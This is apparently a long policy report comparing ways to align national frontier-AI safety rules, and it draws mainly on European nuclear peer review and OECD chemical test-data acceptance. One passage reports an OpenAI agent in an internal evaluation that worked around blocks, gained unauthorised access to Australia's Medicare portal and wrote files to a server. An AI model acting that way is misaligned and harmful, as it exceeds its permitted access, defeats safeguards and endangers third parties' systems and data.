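# Reference levels, mutual recognition and soft-law committees as routes to international AI safety standards

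## Why national AI safety rules differ and what it means to align them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the few companies that build them. A single model can write software, answer medical questions and search the web. Companies offer the same models in many countries, but each government decides for itself what a developer must do before and after release, so the rules differ. Governments can bring the rules closer together in three main ways. They can agree on minimum levels that every country's rules must reach, and check one another's rules against them. They can accept one another's approvals. Or they can let an international committee write non-binding standards that each country adopts as it sees fit.

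Aligning, or harmonising, rules here means removing the differences that matter for safety, though the texts may still differ. Two countries that both require outside testing for a dangerous ability are aligned on that point, even if one requires it by statute and the other through a licence condition.

### Bodies that test and bodies that regulate

A regulator can demand documents, forbid a release or order a company to withdraw a product, and a company that refuses breaks the law. The European AI Office has powers of this kind. The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on the developers of the largest models, and the Office can extend those duties to a smaller model by designating it, as *Toward a Federal Framework* explains (Center for Strategic and International Studies, or CSIS, a research institute in Washington).

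A testing institute has expert staff, but it has access to models only as long as companies grant it. The best known is Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 and which examines new models before their release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies hand models over and depends on their goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says voluntary cooperation therefore does not guarantee access to models before release, notice of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. In the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), its staff say they do not wish to mandate requirements and hope to establish good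 practice that could later feed into formal standards.

Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its guidance is also advisory. Companies don't have to follow the practices for handling incidents in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The White House's framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models is also voluntary, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026).

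Most of these bodies belong to a testing network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Until 2025 it was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose mission statement commits members to technical alignment on research, testing and guidance, but not on law. When the network was renamed, it narrowed its focus to the science of measurement and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

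In September 2026 the difference between the two kinds of body began to matter. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies could withhold new models from the British institute. For Anthropic, it was the second such refusal within a month. The US government was behind at least part of this. It had asked developers not to share unreleased models with the institute, a request it dropped in October, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A British regulator could have responded by keeping the models off the British market until it had seen them, but the institute had no power to do so.

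### Why the rules differ

National rules differ partly because of where the companies are. Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, said in December 2026 that he opposed a law requiring independent tests of frontier models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his argument that the United States and China dominate frontier development, so Britain could lose access to their models if it passed such a law alone. The Commons committee starts from the same fact but reaches the opposite conclusion, listing the missing power to demand access to models among ten gaps in British law. The September episode gives the committee some support, since the institute's access came into doubt even though Britain had passed no law. But Reynolds is mainly worried about whether British firms and citizens could still use the models, and the episode offers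 no evidence on that. The EU did legislate for the same developers, but its market is far larger, and a company would be more reluctant to leave it.

Governments also disagree about the stage at which to regulate AI. In July 2025, the UK minister Feryal Clark was asked whether the AI Security Institute would get statutory powers. She replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Under this approach, the health regulator oversees AI in hospitals and the financial regulator oversees AI in banks. The EU does some of this too, but it also puts duties on the developer of the underlying model. Governments differ on which harms to cover as well. The American state bills that CSIS compared all deal with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control.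 The EU's code of practice adds large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights. Voters could reasonably prefer either list, so expert discussion alone is unlikely to remove the differences.

### What the differences cause

Differing rules can make a developer report the same incident twice, on two deadlines. After a serious incident, New York's law gives a developer 72 hours to report, while the EU's code gives it two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Tshilidzi Marwala points out in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* that large companies can pay lawyers to keep track of dozens of such regimes and small ones often cannot. The patchwork can therefore protect the firms that are already biggest. Big firms object to it too, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "harmonized frameworks" on transparency and accountability. OpenAI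 would save money under such a system, but that doesn't make the request wrong.

Testing raises the same problem in a more technical form. The paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that institutes will discover where they need common methods once they have run enough tests. It says they might then specialise, with one concentrating on biological risks and another on how to look inside models. Specialising only makes sense if the institutes can use each other's results. Repeating tests still has some value, because a second tester may catch what the first one missed.

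Differing rules also leave gaps. Lawmakers often use the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training to decide whether a law covers it. The EU's heaviest duties start at 10^25 operations. California and New York start at 10^26, and only for developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. A company that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore has the full set of duties in the EU and none under the two state laws. CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, put around fifteen models between the two thresholds in May 2026. Marwala fears something worse, that developers will move their work to wherever the safety checks are lightest, though he names no company that has done so. Even without moving, a developer can use the threshold gap by offering a model first, or only, where fewer duties apply.

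The hardest effect to undo is harm in a country that had no say in the rules. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that can act on the internet by itself, gained unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI was using the model in an internal evaluation that involved looking up answers about Australia. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent worked around blocks and wrote files to an internal server, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026). OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the company discovered the incident in August and emailed a general Australian government mailbox on 10 September, and that the report reached the country's cyber security centre five days later.

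Australia belongs to the testing network but did not get the news any sooner because of it. A rule requiring approval before release would not have helped either, because OpenAI was not releasing anything. Whatever countries agree to align, they have to decide whether it covers unreleased models. Albanese ordered an urgent review and said its findings would inform planned legislation on AI standards.

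### One model, three countries

A *standard* is an agreed written specification of what a product must achieve or of how to do something, such as run a test. It is binding only if a law or a contract makes it so. *Conformity assessment* means demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements, according to the international definition in NIST's *Conformity Assessment*, though the result can be that it doesn't. It includes testing, inspection, certification and accreditation, which is the assessment of the bodies that do this work. BSI, the British standards body, distinguishes between assessment by the maker, by the customer and by an independent third party. An *approval* is the regulator's decision, usually after such an assessment, that a company may put a product on the market. *Transposition* means writing an internationally agreed requirement into national law or formal guidance.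 The *home regulator* is the authority in the country where a developer builds a product, and a *host regulator* is the authority in a country where people use it.

Suppose a company in country A builds a model that might be able to break into computer networks without human help, and wants to offer it in A, B and C. A's law lets the company test for this ability itself and file the result. B's law requires an independent test. C has no law on the matter. Without any alignment between the three countries, A's regulator reads the company's file, B's regulator commissions a test, and C's regulator learns about the model from news reports. The company can launch in C while B's test is still under way.

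Suppose the countries agree on a reference level, a minimum requirement against which they will check each country's rules and practice. It requires that, before release, someone other than the developer test for this ability and the regulator see the full result. A has to change its law, C has to write one, and B already complies but can go further. Before release, each regulator applies its own national rule, examines the evidence and makes its own decision. The company may well face three tests, but no country can require less than the reference level. The countries then use peer review to check whether they have kept to the agreement. Regulators from B and C read A's own account of how it meets the level and question it. They review A's regulatory system rather than this particular model, and may do so years after the release. European nuclear regulators work along these lines.

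Under mutual recognition, the home regulator does nearly all of the work. Country A's regulator tests the model, or accepts a test by a body it trusts, and issues an approval. The regulators in countries B and C check that the approval is genuine and covers the version on offer, then let the model in without a new test. An agreement can also cover only test results, in which case B's regulator accepts A's measurements but sets its own pass mark. With reliance, the loosest variant, B's regulator reads A's assessment, uses as much of it as it finds convincing and keeps the final decision. This requires a copy of the assessment but no treaty. Mutual recognition is the easiest way for C, which has no testers, to get a model that somebody has checked, but C is also the country least able to notice if A checked badly.

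In the soft-law version, officials and experts from the three countries sit on a committee and write a standard for the test that specifies which practice networks the testers set up, how many attempts the model gets, what tools it may use, and how to report the score. No country has to adopt it. A's regulator might write the method into its formal guidance and run the test that way before release. B's might accept it as one of several good methods. C's might publish a translation and leave the rest to the company, so C would not require a test before release. If two countries adopt the method, each can at least interpret the other's results.

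The routes differ in what the countries share, and so in what B's regulator still has to do before a release. With reference levels, the countries share a requirement, so B's regulator has to carry out or obtain a test and then decide. With mutual recognition, they share a decision, which leaves B's regulator little to do but means that a mistake in A becomes a mistake in B. With a soft-law committee, they share the text of a standard. B's regulator still does everything itself, including choosing whether to use the text, but it doesn't have to invent a method.

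Countries can combine reference levels, mutual recognition and soft-law committees. Before country B accepts country A's approvals, it should know that A's requirements are about as strict as its own and that A measures in the same way. A reference level and peer review can help establish the first, and a common test standard can help with the second. Marwala proposes a similar mixture, in which countries recognise one another's certificates when a system has met technical standards from an inclusive body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In *Position* (2026), a paper on technical standards for AI, laws set the thresholds and provide enforcement, while standards give everyone a common way of describing risk. The paper also raises the main objection, that standards can shut out small firms and companies from poorer countries that lack the staff to comply. Its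 remedy is open standards that are cheap to apply. Marwala has a related worry that the committees may write the preferences of a few members into the technical rules for everyone.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), a paper on making national AI rules work together, includes mutual recognition of national risk assessments, not just shared tests, among the testing network's purposes. That would be a large step for a group whose best-known members cannot approve or refuse anything at home. These institutes can share their findings, but they make no decisions that other countries could recognise.

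Two features of frontier AI affect how well countries can align their rules. The models change within months, so a requirement, approval or standard may be out of date before countries agree on it. Only a handful of firms, most of them in the United States and China, can build these models, so nearly every other country hosts models built elsewhere and has few approvals of its own to offer in return.

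## How shared minimum levels and peer review work

European nuclear regulators have used shared minimum levels for about twenty years. Each country licenses its own reactors under its own law. The heads of the national safety authorities meet in the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), which cannot give them orders. In November 1999 WENRA set up a working group to find where its members' requirements for existing reactors differed in substance and suggest what to do about it. Nine countries tested a method between 2000 and 2002. Seven more from central and eastern Europe joined WENRA in 2003, and seventeen countries took part in the main study, which lasted two and a half years.

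WENRA (2006) published the results and defined harmonisation as "no substantial differences between countries from the safety point of view", both in each state's formal requirements and in how plants implement them. A country with stricter rules still counted as harmonised, so no country had a reason to weaken its rules to match a neighbour's.

WENRA counted only two things as national requirements: binding laws and regulations, and non-binding recommendations that the regulator had formally issued and used in granting licences. It did not accept a plant operator's own documents, an order to a single operator, or a voluntary agreement between the regulator and the industry. It excluded voluntary agreements because nobody can guarantee they will last when companies reorganise or money gets tight, though it added that countries relying on them were not necessarily less safe. Under the same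 rule, the access that AI companies give Britain's AI Security Institute would not count as a requirement, however well it worked in practice.

### From a draft level to a national grade

The working group began by choosing eighteen topics, such as fire protection, staff training and emergency procedures. It picked only topics where it expected countries to differ. The list therefore did not cover all of reactor safety, and WENRA warned against using it as if it did.

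For each topic, one lead country wrote the first draft of the reference levels. It selected the most important requirements from the safety standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental nuclear body in Vienna, and added the most important recommendations from the IAEA's guides. Every item became a "shall" sentence, even where the IAEA only makes a recommendation, so that reviewers would treat all of them alike. The levels are short. For example, the current edition (WENRA, 2021) requires the operator to issue a written safety policy and have a long-term staffing plan for work that is important to safety. According to a footnote, the plan should look three to five years ahead in detail, and at least ten years ahead for retirements. The levels leave out legal and technical detail because the members have different legal systems and several types of reactor.

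A country could also propose a level from its own law that went further than the IAEA's standards. It had to show that the rule already applied to its existing reactors. The group also had to agree, by consensus or by a majority with one vote per country, that the addition would help safety and harmonisation. Countries added very few levels this way. The IAEA's standards were already rising, and many WENRA members sat on the committees that wrote them.

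Each country then answered two questions about every level. Is there a national requirement that meets its substance? Have all the operating plants in the country implemented it? The answer to each question was a letter:

- A: yes, the country already matches the level in substance.
- B: no, but the country can justify the difference on safety grounds.
- C: no, and the country should close the gap.

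A country could get C for its law and A for its plants, which meant every plant did something that no published rule required. WENRA accepted only certain reasons for a B, such as a new regulation that would cover the level by the end of 2005, another national rule that already did the same job, or a gap in an old plant that was due to close.

The working group then split into two panels, in which regulators challenged other countries' grades and questioned their evidence. A country that could not convince its panel had to bring more evidence or change its grade, and was graded C in the meantime. Afterwards the whole group discussed any levels that countries had understood differently, and the lead country rewrote them. All the countries then graded themselves again against the final wording.

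They also became stricter over time. In the early sessions they accepted a national rule that broadly resembled the level, but they found this test hard to apply consistently. They therefore began to look for the level's key words in the national text, and a missing word usually turned an A into a C. Near the end, every country regraded its earlier answers by the stricter test and based a national action plan on the remaining Cs. In Stockholm in December 2005, the heads of the authorities committed to harmonising their regulatory systems by 2010, with the reference levels as the minimum.

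### The 2006 results

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National requirements | 2,703 (55%) | 195 (4%) | 2,049 (41%) | 4,947 |
| Plants | 4,349 (88%) | 291 (6%) | 307 (6%) | 4,947 |

Each row adds up to 4,947, which is 291 reference levels times 17 countries. The plants also received 291 Bs, but this is a coincidence. National law had more than six times as many gaps as the plants did.

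The difference between formal requirements and plant practice was largest for subjects that a legislator might not think to regulate. Only about 30 per cent of the countries formally required plants to meet the levels on safety policy, but nearly all the plants met them. Only two of the seventeen countries had a rule on long-term staffing plans. WENRA thought that operators were responding to regulators' decisions and informal agreements that fell outside its definition of a formal requirement, or were acting on their own initiative because they carry the main responsibility for safety. WENRA (2011) reported that France, for example, had few formal regulations on the design and operation of its nuclear plants at the start of 2006, but that only about 15 of roughly 300 levels needed better implementation there.

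Part of the difference may come from how WENRA did the checking. The panels could read a country's law and search it for key words, but for the plants they relied on what each regulator knew from its own inspections and files. WENRA acknowledged that it had verified the plants less rigorously than the law, so the 88 per cent figure is less reliable than the 55 per cent. The legal figure may also understate how closely national laws matched the reference levels, since a C could mean that a country had no rule at all or that its rule lacked one word. For this reason WENRA warned against using the grades to compare how safe different countries' plants were.

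### Deadlines and revisions

WENRA missed its 2010 target. In January 2011 it reported that every country had made significant progress, but that some would need a few more years to finish the legal work. In many countries, the government or parliament has to approve the rules a regulator drafts. Belgium's regulations, for example, had dealt mainly with radiation protection. Its regulator started work on a new set in 2007, and the royal decree that brought in the reference levels dates from November 2011. Changing plants could take even longer. Belgium expected to finish its most laborious work, on fire protection and on calculating the probability of accidents, at the end of 2015. WENRA said the project had taken much more time and staff than it had foreseen.

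WENRA could not say how far the countries had come since 2006 because the levels had changed. It had invited comments on the 2006 version and received 177 on specific levels. Most of the technical comments came from a consortium of electricity companies. WENRA revised the levels in 2007 and again in 2008, after the IAEA issued a new standard on management, and has done so repeatedly since. Each revision keeps the levels up to date, but countries' progress then has to be measured afresh.

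The biggest revision followed the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011, when a tsunami led to the destruction of several reactors. In September 2014 WENRA published 342 levels, 101 of them new or changed, including a new topic on natural hazards. Members committed to writing them into their national rules by 2017. According to WENRA's *Status of the Implementation of the 2014 Safety Reference Levels* (2018), 660 of 5,814 (342 for each of 17 countries), or about 11 per cent, had still not been implemented on 1 January 2018. Three countries had finished, and one still had 123 left. WENRA said in a statement that year that most members had finished or were close to it. That was generous, as seven of the 17 had more than 40 levels left.

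The 2020 edition brought the number of levels to 362. It widened the topic of internal fires to cover all hazards that start inside a plant, and the topic of natural hazards to cover all external ones. It also added material on leadership and on equipment that becomes obsolete. According to WENRA's *Preliminary Status of the Implementation of the 2020 Safety Reference Levels* (2026), the countries together had 147 of 6,154 levels, or about 2 per cent, left to transpose on 1 January 2026. Six countries had none left, and another six had five or fewer. The three furthest behind had 60, 25 and 23 levels open, almost three quarters of the total. The country with 60 is probably Lithuania, which is decommissioning its Ignalina plant and had 64 levels open in 2018. WENRA noted then that only 30 of those were still relevant there.

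These figures cover only national rules and are based on each country's own assessment. WENRA counts a level once a country has published the requirement, even if it has not yet come into force, but a draft still before parliament does not count. The working group has not finished checking the grades against the 2020 levels. WENRA's *Publications* page lists status reports for 2024, 2025 and 2026, all with "preliminary" in their titles.

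### How much the reviewers change

The clearest evidence on whether peer review makes a difference comes from 2016. That year the working group reviewed the 101 levels that were new or changed after Fukushima. Each country had graded its own rules as they stood on 31 October 2015. The reviewers read the reports, sent written questions, then met in three groups of countries. Each country had about an hour at each of three meetings, but the reviewers often needed longer.

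Reviewers asked the most questions of countries that claimed to have the most levels in place. Finland, which said it had nearly all of them, received 183 written questions and comments. Bulgaria received 11 because it had conceded that 100 of the 101 levels were missing from its rules. WENRA's *Peer Review of the Implementation of the 2014 Safety Reference Levels* (2018) concludes that these challenges often reduced the number of levels counted as in place, though generally not by much. Many countries' numbers did change little. Hungary's fell from 85 to 81, and France's rose from 40 to 41. But Germany's fell from 91 to 80, and the Czech Republic's from 45 to 16. Across the fifteen countries with grades, the total fell from 900 to 795, a net reduction of roughly one in nine.

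If that experience is any guide, the 2026 figures will get somewhat worse once the reviewers finish. The drop should be smaller than in 2016, because most of the 362 levels are unchanged from 2014 and other countries have already examined them.

Grades can be inflated without dishonesty. Several levels call for "timely" action, but some countries said their lawyers could not put such a vague word in a regulation and that inspectors ensured timeliness in practice. Some countries asked whether their general rule requiring safety margins covered a level about margins against natural hazards, and the group decided it could. Others thought realistic accident modelling was enough to justify how long safety equipment must keep running in the calculations, but the group disagreed. These rulings work a little like case law. Regulators who have argued over a word then read it the same way when they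 write their own rules at home, and this shared reading may be worth as much as the grades.

The method did not work for the United Kingdom. The British regulator had incorporated the whole set of levels by reference into a guide for its inspectors, as examples of good practice. The reviewers could not compare the guide with the levels one at a time, so they gave no letter grades. They accepted Britain's view that it had implemented the levels and left the country out of the statistics.

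The review also depends on regulators finding time to read one another's reports. They had agreed to review at least the reports of the other countries in their own group, and WENRA recorded that most did so in the first and second rounds. German reviewers read every other country's report in the first round. Austria, which has no operating nuclear power plants, also took part and coordinated one of the three groups.

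The review found important gaps. One clear lesson of Fukushima was that an accident can affect several reactors and spent fuel pools at the same time. In October 2015, four and a half years after Fukushima, only two of the fifteen countries had rules that met the new levels on emergency procedures for such accidents. Countries had had the wording of those levels for just over a year.

### The check of ten severe-accident levels

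After the 2016 review of rules, the working group reviewed plants against ten levels on severe accidents, which are accidents that can melt the reactor's fuel. It chose the levels in January 2018, ran a pilot in 2019 and published the results in November 2023. Regulators listed the equipment at a representative sample of their country's plants and said whether that equipment met each level. Regulators from other countries then asked questions and judged whether the answers were detailed enough and consistent with the level's purpose.

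WENRA (2023) found that all participating countries had implemented five of the ten levels, including those on sealing the containment (the strong building around the reactor), managing explosive gases such as hydrogen, and batteries. For each of the other five, one or two countries reported only partial implementation. The Czech Republic was still building a filtered vent to relieve pressure in the containment, and Hungary had not finished installing backup diesel generators. Bulgaria and the Czech Republic were still working on ways to cool molten fuel beneath the reactor. Ukraine was discussing whether existing equipment could cope with superheated steam, and the Netherlands was reconsidering whether staff could stay in the control room during a severe accident. The five countries reported only seven "partially" grades in total, but these show that regulators were willing to report shortcomings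 at home.

Some of the grades are hard to reconcile. Czechia was graded "partially" on the level about managing pressure and temperature because its filtered vent was unfinished. A separate level requires a filter at any plant that relies on venting, and WENRA recorded it as implemented in every country. Yet Britain was still planning a filtered vent at its pressurised-water reactor, and some units at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant lacked theirs because of the Russian occupation. The wording may explain this, since a plant that does not yet rely on venting does not breach the level. But a reader who saw only the summary would not know that some filtered vents had still to be installed.

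The more serious limit is that no foreign reviewers inspected the plants. WENRA stated that "the situation in the plants themselves has not been verified". The reviewers also did not check whether the equipment had enough capacity to work in all the accidents it was meant for, which WENRA said was the duty of the national authorities. So other regulators found Hungary's account of its generators clear and plausible but had no independent evidence that the generators would start.

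### What the European Union added

Outside reviewers did visit plants after Fukushima, under a separate programme known as the stress tests. In March 2011 the leaders of the EU countries asked for a safety review of every EU nuclear plant. Operators reassessed how their plants would cope with earthquakes, floods and the loss of power or cooling. National regulators reported on the results, and teams made up mainly of experts from other member states reviewed the reports and visited 23 of the 58 sites. The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), which brings together the EU's national regulators, organised the work with the European Commission, the EU's executive.

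The European Commission's *comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012) reports that national regulators found no technical reason to shut any plant, but nearly every plant needed improvements, with hundreds of measures identified in total. At four reactors, staff would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or cooling. Ten reactors had no earthquake sensors on site. In many cases, European plants had still not put in protective measures that countries around the world had agreed on after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. The Commission estimated that the upgrades would cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor.

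The Commission's findings partly matched the grades that WENRA had collected. It found that some countries urgently needed to improve their calculations of accident probability, and that a number had to update their guidelines for severe accidents. Both topics had been among the weakest in plants in 2006, with about 80 per cent of grades at A. The self-assessments had therefore identified the right topics, but they did not show how much work remained. They provided little information on natural hazards because the 2006 list, which WENRA had built around differences its members already knew about, had no separate topic for them. The stress tests found that countries dealt with earthquakes and floods inconsistently, and ENSREG recommended that WENRA write guidance.

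The visits covered fewer than half of the sites, and the Commission said it could not guarantee the safety of any plant, since legal responsibility remains national. ENSREG found that countries had interpreted parts of the test differently, according to World Nuclear News' *Stress tests on the home straight* (2012). Follow-up took most of a decade. ENSREG lists Finland's first stress-test report in September 2011 and its final one in March 2021.

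EU law then made part of the peer review compulsory. A 2009 directive had already made the main international safety principles binding in the EU, and in its preamble the Council of the European Union (2009) said it was useful to build on WENRA's reference levels. A 2014 amendment set a safety objective for the whole EU, strengthened the independence of national regulators and required countries to review one another on a chosen topic at least every six years. WENRA helps choose the topic and writes the technical specification. Its members used the first review, on the ageing of plants, when they revised the levels in 2020.

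The most recent peer review covered fire protection. ENSREG's *2nd Topical Peer Review Summary Report* (2025) describes how 22 countries assessed a sample of their installations, published the results and answered more than 2,600 questions and comments, some of them from the public. The reviewers found no critical deficiencies. For the first time in these reviews, they also visited sites, but only selected research reactors. ENSREG chose the topic in November 2020. Britain, which still takes part voluntarily, published its action plan nearly six years later, in September 2026, as ONR's *Regulator confirms UK nuclear fire safety standards are robust following European-wide review* (2026) reports. The improvements had not yet been made.

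It is hard to say what WENRA achieved by itself. Countries had to write the 2014 directive into national law by 15 August 2017, the same year as WENRA's own target, and many did both jobs at once. The Dutch regulator expected transposing the directive to close some of its gaps against WENRA's levels. Belgium put the directive's new objectives and the new levels into the same decree, and the Czech Republic rewrote its whole body of nuclear law. The levels also come largely from the IAEA. In its severe-accident study, WENRA found that many of the plant improvements it was checking had been in place long before the 2014 directive. Accident statistics can't settle the question either, because the EU's reactors had no major accident before WENRA started its work, so the number could not fall.

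Some national regulatory work traces back to WENRA fairly directly. France drew up a plan in 2005 to bring the missing levels into its regulations. Finland reported that it was copying the levels into its regulatory guides almost word for word. Belgium's regulator and operator met regularly to work through the levels that the country's plants had failed in 2006. Without WENRA, these countries would probably have revised their rules anyway, but later and with more differences between them, though nobody can say how much later. The members' commitment has since become vaguer. In 2005 they promised to harmonise by a fixed year. In the terms of reference adopted in November 2023, which WENRA (2024) reprints, they agree to "strive for" implementation and give no date.

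The European Commission (2022) found that the scope and detail of national nuclear safety frameworks still varied significantly between member states. This is weaker evidence against WENRA than it seems, because the Commission looked at all member states, including those without reactors, and WENRA never tried to make the national texts the same.

### Why each country still licenses its own reactors

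Suppose a company has a licence for a reactor design in country A and wants to build the same reactor in country B. Both countries have written every reference level into their national rules, and reviewers have confirmed this. The company still has to apply for a licence in B, and B's regulator will review the design again.

One reason is that WENRA wrote the reference levels for reactors that are already running, and has a separate set of safety objectives for new ones. WENRA's *Reactor Harmonisation Working Group (RHWG)* page explains that these objectives are qualitative, and that applicants should take them into account in what they submit to regulators. The aim is that new reactors across Europe should be about equally safe, but the objectives don't come with a common licence or application.

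A level also sets a goal without specifying how to meet it. One of the ten severe-accident levels requires a plant to prevent or limit damage to the containment from molten fuel, as far as is reasonably practicable. Some plants keep the fuel inside the reactor vessel, and others deal with it in the pit below, which may be flooded or dry. If A's regulator has approved a dry pit, B's regulator has to decide whether a dry pit will work. Both can apply the same level in good faith and reach different conclusions.

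WENRA never tried to align how regulators make that judgement. Its 2006 study deliberately left out the criteria they use to assess a safety case, the operator's documented argument that the plant is safe. At a Commission seminar in 2012, experts found that countries took significantly different approaches to assessing what would happen if an aircraft hit a plant.

B would also have to review the site, even if it trusted A completely. A regulator cannot approve a plant's flood defences without knowing about the river or coast next to it, and A's review would have covered a different site.

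Finally, the operator in B is legally responsible for safety under the supervision of B's authority, and the EU treaties give the Commission no power to take that over. The Commission noted in 2012 that the EU had no formal procedure for agreeing on technical standards or on how to conduct a safety review. It has since looked into closer cooperation. ENCO's *Benchmarking of nuclear technical requirements against WENRA safety reference levels*, a study for the Commission, included work on what a common European process before licensing might cover.

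B's regulator therefore repeats much of what A's has done, and the reference levels don't allow it to skip the duplicated work. The two countries would need mutual recognition to avoid this repetition.

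## How mutual recognition of tests and approvals works

Europe's nuclear regulators agreed on common requirements but never agreed to accept one another's results. Chemical regulators, by contrast, have had to accept foreign safety tests since 1981. Governments also accept foreign security certificates for computer products, and nearly every country lets foreign airliners land because another government has certified them. These schemes differ mainly in what a country has to accept.

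### Data, certificates, approvals and whole regimes

The most limited form of mutual recognition covers only test data. A company in country A measures how toxic a pesticide is to fish, and country B's regulator accepts the measurement, so the company does not have to repeat the test. B still interprets the result and decides whether to allow the pesticide. It gives up only the right to ignore a sound study because a foreign laboratory did it. Country A does not have to approve the pesticide, so a body that tests products but cannot license them could still supply the data.

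In a certificate, an accredited laboratory or certification body reports measurements and concludes that a product meets a named standard. When a country accepts a foreign certificate, its officials no longer review the measurements. They usually still decide which products need a certificate and what other requirements those products must meet. For example, a ministry can accept that a foreign firewall meets the standard and still buy a different firewall.

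If country B accepts an approval by country A's regulator, B's regulator can refuse the approved product only on grounds that the agreement allows, such as an immediate danger.

A country can also judge another country's whole regime to be equivalent to its own. The European Union does this for personal data. If the European Commission decides that a country protects such data adequately, companies may send data there without asking permission for each transfer. The Commission must review the decision at least every four years and can withdraw it. Because this power applies to the regime more than to any one company, withdrawal affects careful firms as well as careless ones.

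### Chemical safety tests

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs the best-documented scheme for test data. The *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data*, which members adopted in May 1981, requires them to accept data from another member for assessment if the laboratory followed the OECD's Test Guidelines and Principles of Good Laboratory Practice.

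The Test Guidelines are more than 160 agreed methods for measuring things such as skin irritation or how long a substance persists in soil. Good laboratory practice governs how a laboratory plans, runs, records and archives a study. One named person, the study director, is responsible for the whole study. Quality assurance staff who take no part in the study check that the laboratory follows the rules. The laboratory keeps the raw data so that an outsider can later reconstruct what happened. Neither the Test Guidelines nor good laboratory practice defines an acceptable level of toxicity.

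Suppose a German company wants to sell a new pesticide in Germany, Japan and the United States. It hires a German laboratory that Germany's monitoring authority inspects. The laboratory runs the tests once, and the company sends the same studies to all three regulators. The OECD's slogan for the system is "tested once, accepted for assessment everywhere", meaning that the Japanese regulator has to accept the studies as evidence but makes its own assessment. It can look into laboratory practice during its normal review without consulting a monitoring authority (OECD, 2022), and it can ask the German authority for information if it has good reason to doubt the laboratory. Japan also decides which tests it requires, so it may ask for one that Germany does not. It may read the same results more cautiously and refuse the pesticide.

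The 1981 decision came before members had an agreed way to check the laboratories. In 1983 the OECD recommended that members recognise one another's checks on laboratory practice, according to OECD (1995). A 1989 act required members to set up monitoring based on inspections and study audits. It also removed the duty to accept data from countries that had not done so, according to Government of Canada guidance. Countries outside the OECD have been able to join since 1997, and Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have become full participants.

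A new member must accept other countries' test data before they have to accept its own. The status list in the OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes* shows that Chile, Iceland and Latvia must accept data from every country whose monitoring programme has passed an OECD evaluation. Other countries need not accept data from these three, because their programmes have not passed one. Acceptance can also be partial. Argentina's participation covers industrial chemicals, pesticides and biocides (products such as disinfectants that kill harmful organisms), but not medicines. This arrangement gives a government a reason to build a proper inspectorate, since foreign regulators need not accept its laboratories' data until it does.

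Each programme has an on-site evaluation every ten years, according to the OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021). The reports go to a working group of the monitoring authorities. In April 2025 the group discussed reports from five visits and approved the one on Switzerland after a few minor questions, according to the website of the Swiss notification authority for chemicals. The evaluators had found no deviations from the OECD's rules. The easy approval may mean that the Swiss programme is good, or that the authorities are lenient with one another because their own programmes will also be evaluated. A programme could also lose its best inspectors during the ten years between evaluations without anybody abroad noticing.

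The savings are large on paper. The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) puts them at more than €309 million a year for governments and industry. The calculation is in the report's chapter *Quantifying the costs and savings*, and it covers the OECD's whole chemicals programme:

| Source of the saving | € million a year |
|---|---|
| No repeat tests of new pesticides | 206.9 |
| No repeat tests of biocides | 61.3 |
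| No repeat tests of new industrial chemicals | 44.7 |
| No repeat tests of existing chemicals | 0.8 |
| Shared formats and reviews for pesticides | 4.2 |
| Cost of running the programme | −8.4 |
| Net saving | 309.5 |

Almost all of the gross saving comes from the mutual acceptance of data. Nearly two thirds of it comes from only eleven new pesticides a year. The safety tests for one cost about €21.5 million, so testing all eleven once costs €236.5 million. Companies sell a new pesticide in 3.5 world regions on average. The OECD assumed that, without common methods, each further region would reject 35 per cent of the data and make the company repeat those tests:

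€236.5 million × (1 + 2.5 × 0.35) = €443.4 million

The saving is the difference, €206.9 million. If regulators would have rejected only half of the assumed 35 per cent, the saving would be half as large. The OECD based that share on surveys of the industries that benefit from the scheme. It calls the figure conservative because a regulator would be unlikely to accept 65 per cent of the data from tests that used a different method from its own. That is plausible, but nobody can observe how much data regulators would reject without the scheme. The OECD also estimates that the programme spares about 32,700 laboratory animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals. None of these figures measures whether regulators make better decisions.

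### Security certificates for computer products

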